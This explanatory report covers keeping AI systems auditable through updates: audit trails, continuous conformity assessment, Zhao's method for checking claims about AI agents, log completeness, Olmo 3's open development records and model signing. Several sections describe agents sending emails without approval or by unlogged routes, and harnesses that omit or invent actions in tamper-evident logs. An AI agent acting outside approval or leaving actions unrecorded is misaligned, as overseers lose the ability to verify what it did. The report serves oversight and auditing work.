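# Keeping AI systems auditable while they are continually updated

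## What auditability is and how updates reduce it

In an AI audit, someone independent of the work under review systematically checks an AI system, or the organisation that makes it, against stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own published principles. Auditors look for problems such as unequal error rates between groups of people, leaks of personal data or missing safety tests, and report what they find. Finance, aviation and medicine have long used such audits, but the practice is new in AI.

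AI systems are particularly difficult to audit because they keep changing. A developer may retrain the model, reword its instructions, swap a filter or move the service to new chips, but the audit report describes the system as it was on the day of the audit. Passing that audit does not guarantee that anyone can still audit the system after such a change.

### Audit, auditability and their neighbours

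*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Auditability is the capacity to be audited, and it applies both to a system and to the processes that develop, test and maintain it. It depends on documents, logs and traceable data, and on the auditor's access to them. A highly auditable system can therefore still fail its audit, and without records nobody can establish that a system deserves to pass.

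Auditability differs from transparency, which means that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and from explainability, which means that humans can understand how the system works and decides. A developer could open its training records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing, and the system would be auditable without being transparent to the public. Understanding how a system works may also not be enough to audit it, as in a Dutch case that Verma and colleagues recount. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays Dutch student grants used a simple rule to choose whom to check, based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. The rule was easy to explain, but it discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. Outside auditors showed this with data and documents from the agency. The government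 apologised in 2024 and announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

Quality assurance, the planned tests, reviews and records by which a developer checks its own work, is closer to auditing and harder to separate from it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) draw a comparison with a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. An AI system can likewise pass every engineering test and still violate its developer's declared principles. Independence also matters, but Raji and colleagues use company employees as auditors because employees can see training data and intermediate models, whereas outsiders can often only query the finished product. Raji and colleagues concede that such auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Verma and colleagues add that the public does not regard internal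 audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

The two activities also depend on each other. Much of what an auditor reads, such as test results, review notes and version histories, is produced during quality assurance. If a developer tests well but discards the results, the auditor is almost as badly off as if the developer had never tested.

### The layers of an AI service

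What customers think of as "the model" is a stack of parts, and a developer can change each of them separately. At the centre are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from one of the EU's three official standards bodies, lists the records that an assessment should draw on, among them data samples, model weights, code, configuration files, test results, logs, incident reports and change logs. Applied layer by layer to a chatbot, the list comes to roughly this:

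| Layer | A typical change | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer adds recent conversations or drops a source | Samples and a description of the data, its origin, and the date and reason of each change |
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | A stored copy of each version, the name of its parent version, the training code and settings, and that version's test results |
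| System prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text) | A new sentence about tone | The full text of every version and the times when each was live |
| Harness (the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings) | The model sees less of the earlier conversation | Code history, configuration files, and logs that tie each answer to a configuration |
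| Safety filters (separate checks that block some inputs or outputs) | A looser threshold for blocking | Filter versions, thresholds, and samples of what the filter blocked and let through |
| Serving hardware (the chips, and the low-level software on them, that run the model) | A move to another type of chip | A record of which requests ran where, and comparisons of outputs between platforms |

An audit trail joins these records into a time-ordered account of who changed what, when, on whose authority and with what test results. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for its agencies, gives a usable minimum for each entry: the change, who made it, their authority and reason, and the system version.

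An audit trail needs to cover more than the weights, because a user who gets a worse answer cannot tell which layer caused it. The layers also interact. Raji and colleagues cite a machine-learning engineering principle, "Change Anything Change Everything", which holds that models mix their data sources so thoroughly that engineers cannot isolate the effect of one improvement. The principle concerns data, but it seems to apply to a system prompt too, since the prompt precedes every conversation. An auditor who learns that only the prompt has changed cannot assume that earlier findings on unrelated behaviour still hold.

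A system can also be harder to audit when different companies supply the model, the hosting and the product. ETSI proposes that each supplier provide its own assessment results through a machine-readable interface that the final provider's software can query. If a supplier offers no such interface, the final provider cannot include that supplier's results in its own assessment.

### Two kinds of damage

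An update can make an old audit conclusion false. Suppose a bank runs an assistant for questions about loans, and an auditor finds in March that it advises customers equally well in English and Spanish. In May the supplier retrains the model on mostly English data, and the Spanish answers begin to leave out a fee waiver. The audit report still describes March correctly, but anyone who relies on it in June is mistaken. The bank's records are still in order, however, so a new auditor could rerun the March tests and find the fault quickly. Because updates can make audits out of date, a 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) would have audits expire when the system changes.

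An update can also destroy audit evidence without changing the system's behaviour. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients' messages by urgency, and logs each message with its score and the model version. To save storage, an engineer installs a new logging module that omits the version. A patient later complains about a message that waited two days, sent in a week when three versions were running side by side. Auditors cannot tell which version scored the message, or whether the hospital still uses that version. The engineer can start recording the version again, but cannot recover it for the months of entries that omitted it.

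*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, meaning documents, logs and other traces, that answer concrete audit questions. Developers can use this definition as a test after every change. They keep a list of questions, such as which version produced this answer and who approved it, and check that they can still answer each one from the records. If they could answer a question last week but can't now, the system has become less auditable, even if every performance score went up.

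### Regression tests, release gates and rollback

Regression tests are a standard way for software teams to catch bad updates. A regression is the loss of something that worked before an update. To find regressions, a team runs the same set of checks on the old and new versions and compares the results. The bank could have asked both versions the same two hundred loan questions in both languages. A regression test finds only the faults its checks cover, so questions in English alone would have missed this one. Many AI models also give somewhat different answers from one run to the next, so a small drop in performance may be noise. ETSI therefore requires assessors to identify known sources of uncertainty and recommends that they document the spread of results.

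A release gate is a check that an update must pass before it reaches users. A regression test works as a gate only if a bad result stops the release. Rollback means returning the service to an earlier version when something goes wrong after release. To do this, the developer needs to have kept the whole earlier version, including its prompt, settings and filters, because the old weights and a new prompt may never have been tested together. The audit trail must also record the rollback, because it changes what users receive.

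Gates that test only behaviour would have let the hospital's update through. To protect auditability, a gate also needs to check the records: whether each log entry carries a version, whether the change has a named approver, and whether the team can rebuild the previous version from storage. These checks take less work than testing how a model behaves.

### From audit trails to continuous auditing

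In 2020 the main complaint was that the records did not exist. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation, which left developers unaccountable for later claims about them. They pointed to the flight recorders in commercial aircraft, which capture several types of data every second. The raw material was already there, in code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs. AI had no counterpart to IEC 61508, a safety standard that many industries, nuclear power included, rely on for the trails they must keep. Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies develop one with industry and academia. (The EU AI Act has since imposed duties of documentation and logging on high-risk systems.)

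Raji and colleagues supplied a procedure in the same year, with five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it might harm.
2. **Mapping.** They identify the people and components involved and begin a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents, and sometimes write missing ones themselves.
4. **Testing.** They probe the system, including with inputs that they design to make it fail.
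5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results against the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, or advise against launch.

All the audit's documents go into an "algorithmic design history file", an idea from medical devices, so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they consider a virtue. They also admit that fast, iterative development is a challenge for auditability. They recommend further testing after launch, but the full audit comes before it, and a team that ships every week could hardly repeat the audit for each release.

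Accountants faced the same mismatch of speeds decades earlier. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the idea of continuous auditing to a 1989 paper on accounting systems. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) describes the next step, a 1991 proposal at AT&T Bell Labs for software to monitor a large billing system and find faults in the data. In continuous auditing, software collects evidence all the time, compares it with criteria people set beforehand, and reports deviations soon after they occur, whereas a one-time audit shows a system at only one moment.

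Minkkinen and colleagues applied this to AI and looked for suitable tools, scoring published auditing tools and frameworks on six criteria, such as automation, repetition and real-time operation. Eighteen met two criteria or fewer, by far the largest group. They also noted a regress, because software that audits an AI system must itself be audited. They advise keeping the auditing software simple and open enough for people to check. Because the software needs constant access to the AI system, they expect it to suit internal auditors better than external ones, which brings back the problem of independence.

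AuditMAI, the framework named in the 2024 paper's title, grew out of two projects. In one, a federal agency extracted key facts from environmental permits, and in the other, small companies pooled health data on a shared platform. Users wanted to know how confident the system was about each type of fact over time, whether the check for patients' consent had run, and which software libraries a study had used. The answers were spread across programming languages and file formats, so Waltersdorfer and colleagues focus on choosing what to log, collecting it automatically, joining it together and letting people without technical training query it. Their prototype implements only part of the framework, and they acknowledge that relying on two of their own use cases may have biased the requirements.

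### Fraunhofer's continuous conformity assessment

Traditional audits typically happen every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (CABCA), and a fast-changing system can run for much of that time without a check. In January 2026, ETSI published a specification for the CABCA method from a consortium in which Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, had a key role. Under this method, people first collect the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to a system. They then translate each requirement into a risk, a metric, a threshold and a way of measuring, which produces a machine-readable file that configures the assessment software.

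From then on the software runs in cycles, each time gathering evidence, comparing the measurements with the thresholds and issuing a report. A system that passes receives or keeps its conformity status. If it fails, the status is withdrawn or adjusted, and the next cycle shows whether repairs to the system worked. A cycle starts whenever the provider deploys a new model, at set intervals, and after events such as a security anomaly.

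ETSI gives two worked examples with invented companies. The first concerns an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and might expose names or phone numbers. The software scans outputs and logs every week and at each deployment, and the threshold is a leak rate of 0.5 per cent. The measured rate is 0.3 per cent, so the system conforms. The other example is a model that forecasts demand for a retailer's products, and here the metric is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far current data have moved away from the training data. The analyst divides the data into ranges and computes

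PSI = Σ (pᵢ − tᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the share of the training data in range i and pᵢ the share of current data. If orders once split evenly between two regions and three quarters now come from one of them, the index is about 0.27. That happens to be the value in the example. It exceeds the threshold of 0.20, so the model becomes temporarily non-conformant and the company has about a week to retrain it.

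The examples also have some weak points. A system with a leak rate of 0.3 per cent, or 300 flagged entries in every 100,000, still passes because the company's own engineers judged anything below 0.5 per cent acceptable. A provider may also choose to assess itself, which is at best an internal audit. Verma and colleagues recognise internal audits, but outsiders find them less credible than audits by an independent assessor or certification body, which the method also allows.

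Coverage depends on which events trigger a scan. Rewording a system prompt doesn't introduce a new model, so unless the provider has listed prompt changes as a trigger, the ticket assistant could run with the new prompt for up to a week before the next scan. The ticket example also keeps its measurement results for only 180 days, so an outside auditor who came once a year would find the older half of that year's results gone.

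The specification reports no results from a system in real use, so it is unknown how well the method works in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates continuous auditing in general as the most technically demanding and least mature option, because it needs monitoring infrastructure, steady maintenance and skills that internal audit teams often lack. Continuous auditing also works only for requirements that can be expressed as a number, such as a leak rate. A claim such as "the agent acts only within its instructions" needs a good deal of work before software or a human auditor can check it.

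## Checking whether a claim about an AI agent can be audited

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts through other software, for instance by sending emails, querying databases or issuing payments. Companies make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email", and a customer or regulator may later want to know whether such a claim is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a method for checking this. Developers can also use the method to notice when an update has made a claim uncheckable.

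### From a statement to a verdict

The auditor first rewrites the statement as a claim with four parts: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to settle it and who writes each of them, and a rule for reaching a verdict from those records. "Our agent is safe" has none of these parts, so it fails this check without anyone needing to read the logs. Zhao borrows the idea from professional assurance work, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job. Setting the rule in advance also stops a company from reading its logs and then choosing a meaning for a word like "approves" that fits them.

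The auditor then collects the records and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records show that no such action escaped recording, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

The claim is much harder to support than to contradict. One bad email can contradict it, but supporting it requires ruling out emails that nobody recorded, even if a thousand recorded ones are good.

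### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao's worked example involves a firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm and its records are invented, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

The firm states that a person approves every external email. Under its policy, P-7, the agent may send an attachment outside the firm only if the email is covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This claim is narrower than the firm's, because it leaves out emails without attachments and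 because P-7 allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

Three systems keep the records. The agent logs its own actions, the authorisation server logs the authorisations it grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's settings. They include an approval step but let the agent email any domain, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the settings describe what the agent could do and contain no record of what it sent.

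In State B, the auditor also has the three logs for one email. The agent's entry cites a grant, the server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. This email complied, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

In state C the agent has sent an attachment to a press address. Someone confirmed the email in the agent's chat window, and the agent logged the confirmation, but the authorisation server holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period, the missing grant contradicts the March claim. The employee may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, and the only record of the confirmation comes from the agent.

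In state D, the agent logged no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Whether the email was approved is therefore undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake because a person may have approved it, but the auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Until another record identifies the sender, whether the agent sent the fourth email is also undecidable.

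### Intact but incomplete records

State E is possible because the usual protection for logs, a hash chain, detects changes to entries but cannot detect entries that never arrived. For each entry eᵢ, the software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone edits the fifth entry, its hash and all later ones stop matching, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the edit. If the last ten entries vanish, the links between the remaining ones still match.

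Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, produced this failure on purpose, using a service that decides whether an agent may take each action. Shaw set the service's database to confirm that it had saved a decision before the data reached the disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification. The service normally answers only after it has safely stored the record. Shaw ran 70 tests in that mode, covering 13 kinds of fault, and every decision that a client received had a record. Waiting for storage slows the service to about 58 decisions a second for a single customer on the one laptop Shaw used. The log also held thousands of decisions that reached the client too late or never, so an auditor cannot assume that a recorded action took place.

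Records can also be wrong from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness so that it omitted a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. All 28 records still passed the harness's own hash-chain check. They found a similar gap in the unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When a model requests several actions in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 records were missing actions that the model had requested.

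Reading the log more carefully is a poor remedy. In the same study, the best AI reader noticed about half of the records the researchers had altered. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote to the log.

Zhao proves that a second writer is needed. Two versions of March could leave identical records. In one, a person approved every email. In the other, the agent also sent an unapproved email and did not log it. Any rule based only on those records must give the same verdict for both months, and "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them. Signing the log does not help, because the signatures would also be identical. The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and that the agent's side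 may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues show with an altered harness that the agent's side can invent actions.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly does not aim to ensure that the log is complete. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders that number the entries on each channel, including those that carry messages between agents, so that a lost entry leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that have a recorder.

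### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies often make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records in which the versions of the model, tools and controls match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A two-way match between the agent's log and an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
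| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a person approved, valid at the time and covering the details of the action | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the evidence for the two claims above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A check of the chain against a copy of its hash held by another party, and a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
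| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches over-privilege (permissions beyond what a task needs) | Named versions, a repeatable run, and results for each data source beside a trivial baseline | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The claim about the documented agent is the most directly relevant to updates. A draft documentation standard from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A developer that followed it could therefore replace an agent's approval step without having to change any field in the documentation.

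For the evaluation claim, Zhao reran a benchmark for tools that detect over-privilege. A set of five rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, only a little higher than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent as over-privileged. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything.

### The framework behind the method

The method extends *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists five things an auditor needs to know to judge a single action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Each has its own measures, such as the share of relevant actions that are logged or the share of policies for which the log is enough to determine compliance. An agent's run counts as auditable if these measures reach thresholds that suit the deployment, but Nian and colleagues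 give no guidance on where to set them and have not yet carried out a full audit of one system this way.

The paper's most useful result for updates is that compliance with a policy is undecidable if the policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, however many events the system logs. Dropping a single field, as the hospital's new logging module did, can therefore make a claim uncheckable.

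### An update that breaks the link

A firm with simpler records than Zhao's might give each approval a number, have it cover one email, and store only the number, the approver and the time in its approval log. In version 1, a single agent drafts and sends the emails and writes the approval number beside each one in its own log. An auditor can start from any delivery in the mail gateway's log, find the agent's entry for that email, and use the approval number to look up who approved it.

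In version 2, the first agent still drafts the email and waits for approval, but then passes the email to a second agent to send. The second agent logs the recipient and the time, but nobody has told it to log the approval number.

A month later the auditor finds 400 emails and 400 approvals. People may have approved every email, or someone may have approved a draft the agents never sent while another email went out without approval. The totals would be the same in both cases, so the verdict is undecidable, even if version 2 behaved perfectly and every recipient got the same email as before.

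Zhao leaves chains of delegating agents to future work, but the firm's claim in that case would still have been auditable after this update. The firm's authorisation server and mail gateway both log the recipient and the file's hash, so an auditor could match approvals to deliveries without the agent's log. A claim is less vulnerable to changes in the agent when two independently written records both include the details that identify an action.

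### A release gate for claims

The firm could catch the fault by checking its own claim before release. In a test environment, the team has each version of the agent send twenty emails. The team approves eighteen and forces two through without approval. It also approves two drafts that the agent never sends, so that the log contains twenty emails and twenty approvals. A colleague who sees only the records then applies the decision rule.

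With version 1, the colleague finds the two unapproved emails and correctly returns "contradicted". With version 2, the colleague cannot find them and returns "undecidable", so the gate blocks the release. This can be fixed with a small change, in which the first agent attaches the approval number to the email and the gateway logs the number.

The team should also damage the records on purpose, for instance by deleting an hour of approvals, and confirm that the check then returns "undecidable" and never "supported". Zhao suggests a similar experiment to test the whole method, but has not run it. Shaw first ran the checker on a deliberately weakened system to confirm that it could detect losses, since a checker may report no problems only because it cannot detect them.

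Nian and colleagues suggest an easier first step, which is to scan an agent's code before deployment for actions that have no logging or no approval step. The scan finds likely gaps but cannot guarantee what the live system will record. The result of the deployment gate also belongs in the audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a prototype log from which an auditor can list every deployment approval for a given live service.

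### Scoring a whole system

Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck (2024), in *Assessing the Auditability of AI-integrating Systems*, also start from claims, but they score the auditability of a whole system. They studied a feature of Moodle, an open-source platform for online courses, that predicts which students will drop out. They drew seven claims from Moodle's documentation and related papers. For each claim, they checked whether the necessary documents, logs and sources (code, model weights and data) were complete, and then whether an auditor could access them.

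Fernsel and colleagues could audit only three of the seven claims. They rejected the claim that Moodle labels its predictions as AI-generated. The claim that people can choose whether to use the feature was only partly true, because administrators can switch it off but students apparently cannot opt out. They could not check the claim that the model works equally well for students regardless of their finances, because Moodle does not collect the financial information needed to compare the groups.

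A research prototype that also predicts dropouts fared better, partly because its developers limited their claims to one course at one university. But their claim that it protects privacy lacked evidence.

This approach suits a developer who is deciding what to build. Moodle's evaluation mode, for example, discards the model it trained and keeps no predictions for an auditor to inspect. In *Where Is the Evidence?*, Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck describe a plugin they are developing to make the feature easier to audit. The marks are less suited to detecting the failures in Dai and colleagues' experiments, because they do not distinguish a log that a system writes about itself from an independent one.

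The scores also apply to one release, Moodle 4.3. In *Audits for Trust*, Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck recommend the framework as a checklist during development but admit that it takes time and effort. A team that ships every week would probably do better to rerun a few claim checks at each release and save the full scoring for larger changes.

### Power's objection

All these methods reward a developer for making its work easy to check, and the accounting scholar Michael Power has long warned about how that incentive affects organisations. In 1996 he called auditing "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) argues that organisations build control and reporting systems to be ready for inspection. Staff who produce these records every day come to treat them as the facts of performance,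 even when they know how much the records leave out. Critics have documented the effects, including gaming of the measures and more attention to procedure than to purpose.

The email claim has the same weakness. An auditor can check whether a grant exists but not whether the person who approved it read the document. A firm could have one employee approve two hundred documents every morning and still get a perfect result. And if an update replaced attachments with download links, the rewritten claim would no longer cover any emails but would still count as "supported".

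Auditors cannot avoid this problem by going back to vague claims. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires criteria on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence, and "a person approves every external email" does not meet that standard until someone narrows it. Zhao's worksheet at least makes the narrowing visible. It puts the original statement beside the rewritten claim and has a field for what no record can settle, so a customer can see that the new claim leaves out emails without attachments. After each release, the developer could also count the external emails that fall outside the claim. The switch to download links would show up as a jump in that number.

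Power also accepts that an audit trail can strengthen a value by making it visible and workable inside an organisation. A firm that has to produce a grant for every attachment must at least decide who may approve one. To find out whether the approvers are paying attention, the firm would need other evidence, such as how often they reject deliberately wrong documents planted in the batch.

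## The development record of an openly built model: Olmo 3

The records in the email example show what an agent did after release. If an updated model starts to behave differently, an auditor also needs to know how the developer made it and what changed since the last version. Most companies keep their development records private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes them for its Olmo language models.

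### What Ai2 released

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, uses the term "model flow" for everything that goes into making and modifying a model, including every dataset, training stage and checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of the model's training. The model first learns to predict text by training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web pages, academic papers and code. Two shorter stages follow, one on selected material such as maths and code, the other on long documents. Ai2 then trains the model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grading program scores them, and training makes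 high-scoring answers more likely.

| Record | What Ai2 released | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text used for training, and the larger pools it came from (9 trillion tokens for the first stage) | Did the model train on this document? |
| Code | Programs for cleaning data, removing duplicates and training | How did Ai2 select the data? |
| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and the number of chips | Did Ai2 train both sizes in the same way? |
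| Checkpoints | Copies from during training and from the end of each stage | At which stage did a behaviour first appear? |
| Evaluation | The test suite, results, and a tool for removing test questions from training data | Does the model get the scores that Ai2 reported? |
| Logs | Measurements from the training runs | When did a run become unstable? |

Ai2 has worked this way since its first model. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints and with tools that show which data the model saw at each step. The newest release, from 30 November 2026, is a set of five small models with up to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Ai2's *Olmicro* download page also offers the full training state, so others can resume a run from a saved point.

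Small models also make it affordable to repeat the training. The first and longest stage takes about a day for the smallest Olmicro model on one machine with eight chips. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Few auditors could pay that much, so most depend on the checkpoints for larger models.

### What an outsider can work out

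In December 2025 Ai2 updated the family to Olmo 3.1. Suppose an auditor finds that the new reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gives worse medical advice than Olmo 3 Think. The auditor can download both and ask them the same questions on the same hardware, which rules out a difference in serving. According to Ai2, the new model is the old one after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on the same dataset, so new data cannot be the cause. With checkpoints from those 21 days, the auditor could also find roughly when the advice got worse.

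This update only extended training on the same data, yet the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose by more than 20 points. Longer training alone can therefore put an audit out of date.

The version number reveals little about how a model was made. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a chat model released on the same day, by applying the method behind its 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 32-billion-parameter base model, rather than through a longer run. An auditor needs to know each version's parent to choose the right model for comparison.

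The weights behind a model's name can also change. In comparing Olmo 3 with other models, Ettinger and colleagues note that they tested a version of K2-V2, another open model, that appeared online in January 2026, after Olmo 3 did. Anyone who repeats the comparison with an older copy may get different scores. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that used many Olmo checkpoints, took the download site's default version of each but lists a hash for each one, so readers can check whether they have the same files.

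### What the record leaves open

Data, code and logs rarely record why a decision was made. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, normally falls during training according to a schedule. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 planned a schedule over 5.93 trillion tokens but cut it off at 5.5 trillion. An outsider can see from the settings that the schedule was cut short and that this had a small effect on the final learning rate, but not whether the team had run short of time or money or had seen good enough results. Someone has to write down the reason when the decision is made, which is why every audit trail entry under the Australian standard should include one.

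Ettinger and colleagues explain some of their choices. To group similar benchmarks, they ran a clustering program on 23,000 scores from 70 models, chose the cut-off by hand, and moved a few tasks so that each group had one format. An outsider with the scores can try other cut-offs and see whether the groups change, but still doesn't know how many the team tried before choosing this one.

Some claims are hard to verify because they concern things that did not happen. Ettinger and colleagues write that they set aside four benchmarks and did not test Olmo 3 on them before release. This matters because developers who keep checking a benchmark tend to tune the model towards it. Anyone can run the four benchmarks now, but Ai2's own logs cannot rule out an earlier test that nobody logged.

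According to Ai2's announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, its OlmoTrace tool traces outputs back to training data in real time. A matching passage in that data shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but it doesn't prove that the model would have answered differently without the passage.

The record also ends with the finished model. Ai2's partners run Olmo 3.1 for customers over the internet, and only their records could show which system prompt or chips produced a particular answer.

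### Linking versions with hashes

Because Ai2's files are public, many people hold copies, and a later change would be easy to spot. An auditor of a private company needs another way to tell whether someone has edited the records. One solution is to write a provenance entry for each version, containing hashes of its data, code, settings and weights, together with the hash of its parent's entry. For version i,

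Eᵢ = (dataᵢ, codeᵢ, settingsᵢ, weightsᵢ, parentᵢ), where parentᵢ = H(E of the parent version)

The developer then computes H(Eᵢ) and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

In this invented example, a company trains a chatbot first on public documents, then on customers' chats, and finally on maths problems. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

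| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 19d0 (documents) | 5f3a (chats) | e6b8 (maths) |
| Code | c270 | c270 | 88b1 |
| Settings | 0b9e | 4d17 | 4d17 |
| Weights | 71fa | b3c5 | 2e60 |
| Parent's entry | none | a41c | 7be2 |
| Hash of this entry, signed | a41c | 7be2 | d095 |

After version 3 is released, customers complain that the company trained on their names and addresses. An employee prepares a cleaned copy of the chats, whose hash is 9c04, and replaces 5f3a with that hash in version 2's entry. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash now gets 3c6f, but the company signed 7be2, so the signature no longer matches. Version 3's entry also still lists 7be2 as its parent.

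An employee who has the private key can sign version 2 again, but the mismatch with version 3 remains. To remove it, the employee must change the parent field in version 3, which also changes that entry's hash, and sign that entry again. The three entries are then consistent, and the only remaining evidence is a copy of d095 outside the company, for instance in last month's audit report. A developer who wants others to believe its records should therefore give the newest hash to an outside party at every release.

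The company could also have recorded 9c04 from the start while training on the original chats, and every check would pass. A hash identifies a file but does not prove that the training program read it. As with the agent logs, the entries can be intact but incomplete, because a version that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

### Tools for signing models

Developers can use model-signing, a free program maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), instead of building their own signing software. It handles models of any format and size. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, after a year of work with people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The Python package had reached version 1.1.1 by May 2026 (OpenSSF, *model-signing 1.1.1*).

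One command signs a model and another verifies it. OpenSSF lets the signer use an ordinary pair of keys, a certificate, or Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that ties a signature to an online identity, so the signer has no long-lived private key to protect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying the model names the identity they expect, such as the developer's account, and the check fails if someone else signed. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, which makes it harder to replace one without anyone noticing, much like the copy of d095 in the audit report.

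A signature on the weights protects against a swapped or damaged file. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), it confirms that users have the exact model its creators intended. But the signature stays valid when the developer rewrites the system prompt or loosens a filter, because those files are not part of the model. It also doesn't reveal what the model trained on. The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extends the method to datasets and other associated files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, works towards tamper-proof records about models. A developer could already sign files containing a provenance entry, the system prompt and the filter settings along with the weights at each release.

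### Why a rerun may not match

An auditor with a complete record might try to check it by repeating a step. The simplest test is to load the recorded weights, ask a recorded question and compare the answers. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but at a temperature setting of 0 they always take the most probable one, so the same question should give the same answer every time.

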